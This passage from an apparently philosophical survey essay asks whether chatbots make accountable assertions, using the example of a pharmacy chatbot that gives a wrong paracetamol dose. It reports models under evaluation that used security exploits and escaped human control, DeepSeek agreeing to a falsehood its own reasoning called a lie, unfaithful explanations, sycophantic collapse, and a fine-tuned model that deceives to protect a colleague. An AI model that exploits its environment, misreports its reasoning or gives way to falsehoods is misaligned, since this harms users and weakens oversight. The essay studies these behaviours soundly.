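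On this account, the answer could change. Greater accuracy would not give a model a stake, but lasting concerns of its own, such as concern for its reputation, might. The pharmacy has no reason to want a model with such concerns, since it needs only correct doses.

### Can training be a punishment?

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) suggest in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that fine-tuned models already face sanctions. They describe negative feedback in training as a form of normative "sanctioning", Brandom's term. Inferentialism is Brandom's theory that the meaning of a sentence lies in its role in giving and asking for reasons.

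Whether this is right depends on what the feedback does. A rater compares two answers to the same question and picks one. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to imitate such choices by giving each answer a score *r*. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−ln σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the rater prefers "eight tablets" to "twelve tablets". If the reward model scores the two equally, σ gives 0.5 and the quantity is about 0.69. If it scores "eight" three points higher, σ gives about 0.95 and the quantity falls to about 0.05. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make the following as large as possible on average:

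*r*(answer) − β × (drift from the earlier model).

The drift term measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those it had before this stage, and β sets how heavily the drift counts.

Arai and Tsugawa conclude that this feedback establishes which of a model's sentences are correct. They defend a consensus theory of truth for chatbots, on which the interaction between models and people settles what is true. They extend the point to training in which other models rate the sentences and no human takes part.

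But the feedback penalises answers for losing a comparison, not for being false. This is the indifference to truth that *The Polite Liar* describes. If the raters all preferred "twelve tablets", training would reinforce that answer, and their agreement would not protect the customer's liver. Arai and Tsugawa themselves point out that a model would come to "believe" that apples are rainbow-coloured if someone changed every relevant sentence in its training data. They treat this as a sign that models have no direct link to the world, but it also shows why agreement among trainers is a poor standard of truth.

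They know that Brandom warned against confusing what people do with what they ought to do. They answer that a norm looks different from inside a practice, where people follow it, than from outside, where it appears only as a pattern of behaviour. That distinction helps only if the model is already inside the practice, and they interpreted feedback as sanction to help show that it is.

It is also unclear whether the adjustment is bad for the model. It changes the model's internal numbers, much as pressing the button leads the thermometer to recalibrate. In the keynote talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, Schlangen (2025), a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam, adds a problem about who bears the penalty. If users abandon a chatbot that gives bad answers, or its developer retrains it, this gives "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate." Retraining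 changes the model for everybody, but only after the conversation in which the customer got the wrong dose has ended.

### Asymmetric communication

A sanction could be a loss of status, which does not have to hurt. In Brandom's scorekeeping, when the pharmacist cannot back up her claim, she loses a status because her customers stop treating her as entitled to the claim. But a speaker can lose a status only after having had it, and Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that language models never have such a status.

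Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, holds that when a person talks with a model, the human side does everything that involves norms. He sets out three conditions:

- Only people enforce correctness. The customer, or someone else, has to judge that "twelve" is wrong.
- Only people bear commitments and accountability. If she acts on the answer, the consequences fall on her and on those who deployed the chatbot.
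- An output has standing only if people take it up. A reply that nobody reads counts for nothing, and one that a reader rejects counts only as a rejected move.

Fenoglio still thinks that real communication takes place. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication is complete when the receiver interprets an utterance, whatever the sender had in mind. Elena Esposito extended this idea to algorithms, whose outputs people can interpret and respond to although the algorithm understands nothing. Fenoglio combines this idea with Brandom's norms, so that a chatbot's reply enters the conversation without committing the chatbot to anything. He therefore objects to calling a false answer a "hallucination", because the word suggests that the model had a view of the facts and got them wrong.

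Fenoglio argues that more capable models will only tempt people more strongly to treat them as responsible. He discusses an incident from July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which models under evaluation combined unforeseen security exploits to reach a narrow benchmark goal. People lost control of the models for a time, but people had set the goal and the permissions, and human institutions contained the breach and answered for it. He concludes that losing control of a system does not transfer accountability to it.

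His case that models lack normative standing can be laid out as follows:

1. To undertake a commitment is to hold a position in a practice of mutual assessment, where others can challenge and sanction you and you bear the consequences of losing your entitlements.
2. No fact about a system taken in isolation settles whether it holds such a position.
3. A model's performance, including its reports about its own internal states, is a fact about the system taken in isolation.
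4. So no performance, however impressive, shows that a model can undertake commitments.
5. At present, only people hold these positions.
6. So models cannot undertake commitments, and greater capability alone will not change this.

The second premise comes from Saul Kripke's interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. Any finite list of correct sums fits the rule of addition, but it also fits a rule that matches addition so far and gives a different answer for some larger number. Nothing in the list, or in the isolated pupil or machine that produced it, determines which rule was being followed. On this reading, only a community with a shared way of continuing the list can make the next answer right or wrong.

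### Could evidence show standing?

A driving licence is a position in Fenoglio's sense, since driving well does not make someone licensed. This is why experiments on models' knowledge of themselves do not persuade him. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers planted the representation of a known concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model about its state. The model sometimes detected and named the concept. This is evidence of some self-monitoring, but it does not make the model answerable to anybody. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that models treat an imagined speaker as bound to assert only what she believes, but applying that norm to a speaker does not make a model subject to it.

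But if a community confers standing, what a candidate can do is a reason to confer or withhold it. Examiners award driving licences based on how people drive, and parents start holding a child to what she says as she becomes able to answer for it. So behavioural evidence can bear on whether a model *should* have standing, even if it cannot show that the model already has it.

Communities can also be wrong about who has standing as a speaker. Courts in slaveholding American states barred enslaved people from testifying against white people. Enslaved people still made assertions outside court, and their exclusion was wrong partly because of facts about them that the courts ignored. If standing depended only on the position a practice assigns, it would be hard to explain what the courts overlooked. The example shows that a test based only on social position leaves something out, not that chatbots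 are in a similar situation.

Fenoglio's view also has trouble accounting for how people already treat chatbots. In a passage that Schlangen quotes, Brandom writes that practices of "taking and treating" individuals as committed bring commitments into being. Users who complain that a chatbot has contradicted itself are treating it as committed. Fenoglio says they are mistaken, so he needs to identify something other than their treatment of the chatbot that makes them wrong. The most obvious candidate is that the assessment goes only one way, because the model doesn't keep score on the user. But when a model points out that a user's question conflicts with her earlier message, it seems to be keeping score. To deny this, Fenoglio has to explain what goes on behind the behaviour, which is the kind of question he wanted to set aside. He sometimes makes claims about the model's internals anyway,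 as when he writes that it cannot have absorbed the reasons behind its raters' preferences because "there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside." He needs evidence for that claim.

The argument about rules cannot fill this gap, because it applies equally to a person considered in isolation. The fifth premise, that only people currently hold positions in the practice, is what separates people from models in the reconstruction.

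The claim that behaviour cannot show standing is therefore largely a stipulation. Fenoglio says he designed his criterion so that no benchmark could test it. The stipulation is useful because it blocks a quick inference from fluent self-description to responsibility. The substantive claim is the fifth premise. The best defence of it is that the customer may stop treating the chatbot as entitled to talk about doses, but this has no consequences for the chatbot. That defence depends on Butlin and Viebahn's idea of a stake, so the two accounts are less independent than they look.

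### What different institutions could change

Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a position, which is a significant concession. Suppose a regulator registered a medical model, required it to answer challenges from patients, published its record, and suspended it when too many challenges succeeded. People could then challenge and sanction the model within an established practice, even if the law did not make it a legal person. It would still be unclear whether the model itself bore the consequences of a suspension, or only the company that sold it.

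The asymmetry thus depends on institutions, though it may not depend on capability. That dependence is hard to reconcile with Fenoglio's stronger claim that norms belong on the human side because of what taking part in language requires. Capability would also matter indirectly, since setting up such a register would be pointless for a model that could not answer a challenge.

His claim that people bear all the accountability also has a gap, because showing that a model is not accountable does not show that some person is. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments and entitlements of speech are directed, holding between particular speakers. When the customer asks "How do you know?", she is asking whoever told her about the tablets. If the chatbot cannot owe her an answer and nobody at the pharmacy spoke to her, perhaps no one owes her one in this directed sense.

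### Participation and personhood

In an earlier paper, *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), Schlangen tries to explain what taking part in a practice involves by distinguishing *norm conformance* from *norm participation*. A captioning program trained on labelled photographs outputs "There is a tiger" when the picture shows a tiger, and so conforms to a norm. A person who says the same thing can also offer the norm as a reason, and others can dispute it. A friend might reply that the animal is a leopard, because tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, or ask who decided that people ought to talk that way.

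Such exchanges are a large part of ordinary talk. One study that Schlangen cites found that about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged twelve to eighteen months led to a "repair", in which misunderstandings are sorted out. Another found a repair attempt about every 1.4 minutes in conversations across several languages. Disputes about a word occasionally go to court. In 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes. Schlangen uses such disputes to answer the objection that a sufficiently accurate program would need no repair. A program can be accurate only if there is a settled standard, and a word like "weed" has none.

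On this version of the view, advances in AI could change whether a model counts as a participant. Schlangen illustrated the view with a GPT-3 model that could not see the objects a user held up to the screen. Many current chatbots can process images, ask what a user meant, and argue about whether a tomato is a vegetable. If participating means being able to appeal to standards when challenged, models can approach it by degrees, and researchers can measure their progress.

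In the 2025 keynote, Schlangen argues instead that language models do not assert, because assertion requires personhood and they are not persons. He links assertion to personhood through commitment. Breaking a commitment must be able to have consequences, from mild annoyance to loss of freedom, and only an individual with reasons to care for itself can suffer them. A human being has one body, keeps herself alive, and cannot be brought back after she dies, whereas a chatbot has no such single existence and is maintained by other people, who can restore it from a backup. Listeners may come to believe what a chatbot outputs, but they are not entitled to rely on it as they could on a person's word, because nobody has committed to it.

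Schlangen points out that the argument can be reversed, since someone who is sure that chatbots assert, and accepts that assertion requires personhood, must conclude that chatbots are persons. The argument therefore needs independent reasons to deny that they are persons, which his list of differences is meant to supply.

The best reply is that Schlangen's list mixes features that matter for commitment with others that do not. If doctors could restore a dead pharmacist from a backup, she could still mislead a customer and owe him an apology. The feature that matters is having reasons to care for oneself, which is close to what Butlin and Viebahn mean by a stake. Schlangen does raise one real difficulty, which is that a sanction needs a definite target. It is unclear whether the speaker on the pharmacy's website is the underlying model, the copy that ran during one conversation, or the character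 that the company's instructions created, and a penalty for one of these might have no effect on the others.

### Can an optimiser respond to a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that the obstacle lies in how developers build these systems. Sarma holds that a norm can govern a system only if the system treats some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit elsewhere can make up for crossing them (*incommensurability*). The system must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one (*apophatic responsiveness*).

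Sarma argues that the stopping mechanism cannot be a form of reasoning. Finite systems sometimes malfunction, and a system that had to work out whether its own reasoning was faulty would be using that faulty reasoning. A second monitor could check the first, but it would need a third, and so on. Only a direct interrupt ends the regress, like the pain that makes someone pull their hand off a hot stove before thinking.

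Training on human feedback seems to rule out both conditions. It combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one score. Sarma imagines a system that gets 100 points for accuracy and 10 for pleasing the user. It will sacrifice accuracy as soon as doing so brings 101 points of satisfaction. A model trained this way also cannot truly stop, because a refusal is just another output that scores well. Training it to refuse only gives refusals more weight, which is why cleverly worded prompts can get around them. An external filter that blocks dangerous answers shows that the model lacks a boundary of its own.

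The arithmetic does not show that an optimiser must give way under pressure. If pleasing the user can never earn more than 10 points, it cannot offset a loss of 100, so a system with a single score will keep the boundary whenever it knows where the boundary lies. It might still accept a small risk of inaccuracy to please the user more, but people who speak in good faith also accept small risks of being wrong. Sarma could answer that such a system keeps the boundary for the wrong reason, but that would be a different objection.

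A more serious problem is that the argument infers how a system works from how it came about. The score guides training, but the finished chatbot normally does not calculate it when it answers a customer. Natural selection is also an optimiser, and it produced human beings, who are Sarma's only clear example of agents. Sarma replies that optimisation does not fully determine what people do, whereas it does determine everything a language model does. But the training method cannot establish that optimisation determines everything the trained model does.

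*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two common ways of debunking the idea that language models have minds. One shows that a model's humanlike behaviour breaks down in new conditions, and the other offers a less flattering explanation of what causes that behaviour. The paper finds that neither makes a conclusive case against attributing any mental states to models. Sarma sets aside questions about consciousness but uses both strategies, citing models that flatter users or yield to manipulation and explaining these failures by reward maximisation. People also flatter and give in to pressure, but Sarma treats their failures as lapses in a capacity they still have, and takes a model's failures as proof that it never had the capacity. Sarma also holds that outside observation can show that the capacity is absent but never that it is present. No model could therefore pass Sarma's test, which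 makes it about as closed to evidence as Fenoglio's.

The accounts disagree most about what would have to change before a model could be under a norm:

| Account | What it requires of a speaker | Could better models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | Descriptive function, and credibility that others track, that the speaker responds to and that is bad for it to lose | Not through accuracy alone; a model that was conscious or had concerns of its own might |
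| Arai and Tsugawa | Feedback that marks its sentences as correct or incorrect | Fine-tuned models already do |
| Fenoglio | A position in a practice of mutual assessment | Not through capability; new institutions might provide one |
| Schlangen (2022) | The ability to offer, defend and dispute norms as reasons | Yes, by degrees |
| Schlangen (2025) | Personhood, including reasons to care for itself | Not through better conversation; it would have to be a different kind of entity |
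| Sarma | Absolute boundaries and an interrupt that stands outside optimisation | Not by scaling up current methods; a different architecture might |

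## Do models justify their claims and correct them when challenged?

Schlangen's 2022 account treats taking part in a norm as giving reasons and responding to objections, which researchers can test. A pharmacist who tells a customer "twelve tablets" should give him her actual reasons if he asks. She should change her answer if he shows her that the packet contradicts it, but not merely because he gets annoyed. She should also say at the start if she is unsure, and stop giving people the wrong number once she knows the right one.

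### Stated reasons and actual causes

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and users can ask for an explanation afterwards, but either text could be plausible and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the question. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Similarly, in experiments from 1977, Nisbett and Wilson found that people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

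Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, for example on whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. Over 7,000 such pairs, the researchers calculated

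gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own criteria that outsiders lack.

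However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

An explanation can also help people predict behavior without describing its cause. A shopper who says she buys branded tablets because they work faster may actually buy them for the packaging, but her explanation would still help you guess what she will buy next. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) comes closer to causes by testing whether a model's answer depends on each written step. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five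 of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. When the figure is low, a reader cannot assume that the answer depended on the steps shown. The stated reasons may still be genuine, because someone with two good reasons for a claim can lose one and still hold it.

Deployers have little information for comparing models on this point. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

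### Defending a verdict under questioning

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested whether models can defend their reasons, using 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. Nine models each gave a verdict. A judge model then classified the argument, for example as an argument from consequences, using a catalogue by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his co-authors. Each type of argument comes with critical questions. The judge adapted these to the case, and the model had to answer them. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored whether the defence made believable claims that bore on the conclusion and gave enough reason for it. The researchers did this separately for the reasoning before the verdict and for the justification given to the reader, which produced 6,778 scored defences.

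The defences failed on at least one criterion in 18% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 55% of its cases and Llama 3.3 in 51%, together accounting for about two-thirds of all failures, while GPT-5.4 failed in 1%. GPT-5.4 and Claude were both judges, and they marked Claude down about equally often, so favouritism does not explain Claude's poor result. Models rarely contradicted themselves when questioned. More often they weakened the claim with "might" and "could" without retracting it.

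The public justification used a different type of argument from the earlier reasoning on 20% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences doubled from about 8% in the reasoning to 16% in the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how much the models had reasoned about consequences. The earlier reasoning also held up slightly better under questioning than the justifications did, though the models had access to both texts when they defended it.

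The scores measure accountability imperfectly because they cannot distinguish evasive hedging from an honest concession. A pharmacist who weakens "twelve is safe" to "twelve may be safe for some adults" might be dodging the question or responding to a good objection. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tests in which the model has a real role and the other party can accept or reject its concessions.

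### Can models report their own internal states?

Faithful explanations would be easier to get if models could observe their own processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether they can. He recorded a model's internal activity when it was about to reply to "Tell me about" a given word, and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference, which represented the word's concept, to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an "injected thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. To count as a success, it had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

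Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a model stands by its words. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model disowned it as an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's internal activity before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. So whether the model disowned the word depended partly on an earlier internal state, not only on whether the word fitted the text.

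Other results suggest caution about models' reports on themselves. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that seemed able to report its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its wording is. Later tests showed that its reports followed the style of the text, which any reader could see, rather than the setting. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that when concepts were injected into open models, the probabilities they gave to possible replies reflected the injection, but the replies they produced denied it by default. A model's denial is therefore also weak evidence about its internal state. Training can help, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light fine-tuning raised detection of injected concepts to as much as 95.5%. But a model that can report an injected concept may still be unable to report why it gave a particular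 answer.

### Evidence and pressure

A speaker should drop a claim when shown that it is false, but not when somebody merely insists that it is. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested the two situations separately in four small open models. When a model had answered correctly, they suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" Two Llama models gave in more than 70% of the time, Gemma 3 4B half the time and Qwen3 8B 17% of the time. When a model had answered wrongly, they showed it a reference note with evidence for the right answer, and it corrected itself in 54% to 64% of cases. The same note led to fewer corrections when they presented it as the user's own opinion.

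Developers try to train away *sycophancy*, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of truth. But a model still needs to change its answer when the user is right. On a fact-checking task, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure reduced how often it gave in by 33 percentage points, but also cut its valid corrections by about 50 points. Training for both aims at once only partly solved the problem. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drove both kinds of change, which may be why they are hard to separate.

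Most models keep their claim when a user objects once without giving evidence. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to scripted objections such as "That's completely false". The models kept their claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in under 1% of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so keeping the claim was usually right on those questions. Only 12% of replies named a source.

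Longer arguments are much harder for models. In the *SPINE* experiment (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a second model played a user who firmly believed something false and made a new argument at every turn. The tested model was counted as collapsing only if it endorsed the falsehood as a general truth in its own voice.

| Model | Collapsed on false facts within 5 turns | Collapsed on false facts within 25 turns | Collapsed on stereotypes within 25 turns |
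|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

Each column covers 100 questions, and the figures for false facts include two to eight questions per model where the first answer already lacked the correct fact. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better than false facts because developers train them not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to stand by facts. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position most often, in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for faulty logic.

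In one run, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user on the twelfth turn. Its written reasoning had described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. The correct fact still appeared in the reasoning in 83% of the cases where DeepSeek and Gemini gave in to a false claim, and in 50% of Claude's. If the written reasoning is any guide to what the model computed, ignorance does not explain most of these failures.

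Few real customers would argue for 25 turns without conceding anything, so the later figures probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. But even the five-turn figures are high for a service that gives medical information.

Models that answer well at first can still abandon correct answers under pressure. *CausalT5k* (2026) reports that on its causal reasoning test, pressure reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct answers from 97% to 27%, but GPT-5.2's only from 88% to 85%. Models can also keep giving answers that the evidence has ruled out. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that in tests with video clues, four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3, repeated a refuted answer 15% to 29% of the time, and 14 open models did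 so 29% to 65% of the time.

### Confidence and abstention

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A common way to measure this is to group answers by stated confidence and add up, over all the groups,

(share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. A model with zero calibration error could still leave the pharmacy's customer unable to tell which answers to doubt, for example if it claimed 80% confidence in every answer and got 80% right.

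Research reviewed by Alnasser and colleagues suggests that a confident tone is a poor guide to whether a model is right. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models express more confidence, but that models can sound authoritative even when their confidence is badly calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues found in the same year that models are overconfident in their first answers and then overreact to contradiction, which would explain why the same model can seem stubborn in one exchange and compliant in the next. A model's stated certainty may also fail to reflect its internal probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study of grammar in which models' stated judgements tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

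Hedging carries some information. In the moral dilemmas, the defences with the weakest grounds used words like "might" about 50% more often than the rest. This difference may partly reflect judges marking defences down for hedging.

Whether a model should answer at all depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, declining to answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is above zero only when

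*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

A developer who counts only right answers rewards guessing, because wrong answers carry no penalty. If giving a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as giving the right one is good, a chatbot should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

Models do not seem to adjust to the stakes in this way. When users challenged their advice, the models in the study by Alnasser and colleagues referred them to a professional or other outside authority in 57% of replies about health and 49% about law, but in only about 14% of replies about politics or religion. The researchers conclude that referral depends more on whether an obvious professional exists than on how much is at stake. The rate was only 6% on factual questions, although a factual question can have high stakes, such as one about the maximum dose of paracetamol.

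### How long does a correction last?

If the customer gets the chatbot to accept "eight", whether the next customer still gets "twelve" depends on where the correction is stored.

| Where the correction is | Who can make it | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The user | That user, until the conversation ends |
| Stored memory | The user, if the developer or deployer offers memory | Usually that user's later conversations |
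| The deployer's instructions, or documents the system looks up before answering | The deployer | Everyone who uses that deployer's service |
| The model's weights, the internal numbers set in training | The developer, or a deployer able to fine-tune the model | Everyone who uses the corrected version |

Many chatbots keep nothing once the user closes the window, and *Chatbot apologies* points out that users may not know whether theirs does. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a design that records accepted corrections in a log and outputs "I was wrong about X" only when the log contains a matching entry, so that each admission reflects an actual change. But memory also preserves bad corrections, and in this design a user can overwrite any weakly held belief, even when the system's own documents contradict the correction. If the pharmacy's customers all shared such a memory, a prankster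 might be able to change "eight" back to "twelve".

The pharmacy chain could instead add a table of approved doses to the documents its chatbot uses. That would be quick and reach all its customers, but the underlying model could still give the wrong dose on other companies' websites.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, show how changes to instructions and to weights can work against each other. They fine-tuned three small models on rules about fairness and cheating, either in their original form or rewritten to favour self-interest. The models then chose an action in each of 100 dilemmas and explained their choice. In one dilemma, a colleague was secretly mining cryptocurrency. The original Llama 3.2 11B revealed this, explaining that honesty was the best policy. The version trained on self-interested rules claimed that the colleague was running a simulation, to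 protect his reputation.

Human coders found self-interested reasons in 85% of that version's answers. They found none when it was instructed to be honest and fair, while the opposite instruction produced such reasons in 85% of the original model's answers. These percentages rest on only about 20 coded answers per condition, and the effect varied between models; the fine-tuning changed Qwen 3.5 9B much less. Still, the Llama results show that an instruction can suppress a fault without removing it, so the fault may return if the deployer deletes the instruction. A deployer's instructions can also undo what the developer trained into the weights.

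Nguyen and colleagues propose that auditors treat a model as a "proxy actor" and trace its stated reasons back to its training data, without treating it as morally responsible. They also found that the model versions trained on self-interested rules stated their position most explicitly and consistently. This is a problem for anyone who judges a justification by how coherent it sounds, because a model can defend a bad rule very coherently.

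Correcting a mistake by changing a model's weights reaches the most people, but it can have side effects. For example, training against sycophancy has made models worse at accepting evidence. The customer who noticed the mistake cannot change the weights herself, even if she has a legal right to demand the correction.

### Are chatbot apologies serious?

Chatbots often apologise when somebody corrects them. In *Chatbot apologies*, P. D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz argue that these are at most *rote apologies*, like a bank's recorded message that it is sorry for the delay. They contrast these with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a *categorical apology*, in which the speaker acknowledges the facts, accepts blame, feels regret and promises not to repeat the wrong. Most human apologies also fall short of this ideal, so the paper needs further arguments to show that chatbots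 cannot really apologise.

One argument concerns language. An apology expresses the speaker's own attitude, but a chatbot writes "I'm sorry" because its training text is full of first-person sentences. Repeating another person's "I am angry" does not make someone angry. The other argument is moral. Apologies repair relationships between parties who recognise each other as responsible and can deliberately change how they act. On this view, chatbots cannot make plans or sustain such relationships, and performing better next time would not show a change of heart.

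Treating the apology as make-believe, as Mallory does with chatbot assertions, does not help either. You can learn something about paracetamol by pretending that a chatbot has told you a dose, but pretending that it is sorry only adds to the fiction about the chatbot.

Some evidence supports the charge that these apologies are empty. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, models apologised in a third of their replies, and in 59% of those cases they left the claim unchanged. They apologised more often after strong objections (42%) than after mild ones (22.5%), although the strong objections contained no better evidence. Some of the apologies may not have been admissions of fault, since people also say "I'm sorry, but it's London" when they know they are right. Even so, the customer could mistake the apology for a correction and not notice that the dose has stayed the same.

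The argument about relationships is weaker where it relies on chatbots forgetting. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz accept that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, and a log like the one in *Truth for Believable AI* could provide that signal for particular facts. This would meet one part of Smith's ideal, but it would not make the chatbot feel regret. Lindsey's experiments suggest that some models can report a few of their own states, but noticing an injected concept is very different from feeling remorse.

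### Behaviour and being bound by a norm

Norms could still bind a model that fails in these ways, since the norm of assertion applies even to liars. If, as Fenoglio holds, no behaviour can establish normative standing, then a model would not establish it by justifying its claims and correcting them when challenged.

The experiments are more informative about whether challenging a model is useful. Asking a speaker for reasons is useful if the speaker responds differently to good and bad objections. Current models do so only to some extent. A model that accepts a valid correction may also accept a falsehood from a persistent user, so its agreement is poor evidence that the user is right.

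DeepSeek's answer about traffic lights is harder to interpret. If a person thought that agreeing would be a lie and then agreed, we would blame her because she knew better. The model's reasoning shows that the correct answer was available to it, which makes the failure look more like insincerity than error. But blame also presupposes someone who could have acted on that knowledge and can still be held accountable later. Even if the model had that knowledge, whether it answers better in the future depends largely on what the deployer and the developer change.

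## If the model is not answerable, whose claim is it?

Even if a chatbot cannot answer for its output, somebody else might. A press officer's statement is her employer's claim rather than her own, and the chatbot on the pharmacy's website might speak for the pharmacy chain in the same way. In what philosophers call *proxy assertion*, one party (the *principal*) makes an assertion through another speaker or a device (the *proxy*) and answers for it. If chatbots can be proxies, the chain itself told the customer that twelve tablets were safe, and nobody has to decide whether a program deserves blame.

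### From a bag of flour to a police robot

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, first applied the idea to machines. He imagines a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop for wholewheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa needs some skill with words to do this, but if anyone asks "Why did you buy whole wheat flour?", Bart is the one who should answer.

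Nickel uses the case to divide authorship into supplying a message's content and supplying its force, which makes it a claim or a promise that somebody stands behind. A machine can supply the content, as when Google Maps gives directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk in sentences that no engineer wrote and that perhaps nobody had ever thought of. But it cannot supply the force. Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise, so the force must lie with the person or company that deploys it, "or with nobody at all". He takes that last possibility seriously. A machine's speech does not automatically have a principal, and people may have to assign one by law or convention.

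A principal can also lie through a machine. Nickel describes a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers will pass its shops. If the pharmacy chain had set up its chatbot to overstate doses in order to sell more tablets, the lie would clearly be the chain's.

In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) try to say when a proxy's words count as the principal's. A state that taxes income at 6% is already committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, before any official writes to her. The official's letter puts that commitment into words. He does not need the elaborate intentions Grice's theory requires, because he acts within commitments the state already has.

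Green and Michel then replace the official with machines. A German municipality's camera system automatically sends speeding drivers notices to pay 50 euros. Green and Michel doubt that this system asserts anything, since it has no inner representation of what it is trying to achieve. Its imaginary successor, RobotCop, stops drivers, asks why they were speeding, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. The two argue that the best explanation of such behaviour would include beliefs and objectives, even if the robot was not conscious. RobotCop's statements to drivers are then the police department's speech acts, provided that they express the department's commitments.

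This condition gives an odd result for the pharmacy. The chain sells packets that state a limit of eight tablets, so it is presumably committed to that limit. If only sentences that match its commitments count as its own, the chain would have claimed "eight tablets" but not "twelve tablets", and the customer could hold it responsible only for a correct answer. Green and Michel can't accept this, because they also hold that a tax official who manipulates the figures in a letter has lied on the state's behalf. To cover that case, they must define the official's remit as a range of subjects, not a list of approved statements. If the chatbot's remit is defined the same way, it includes doses, and the wrong dose was also the chain's claim.

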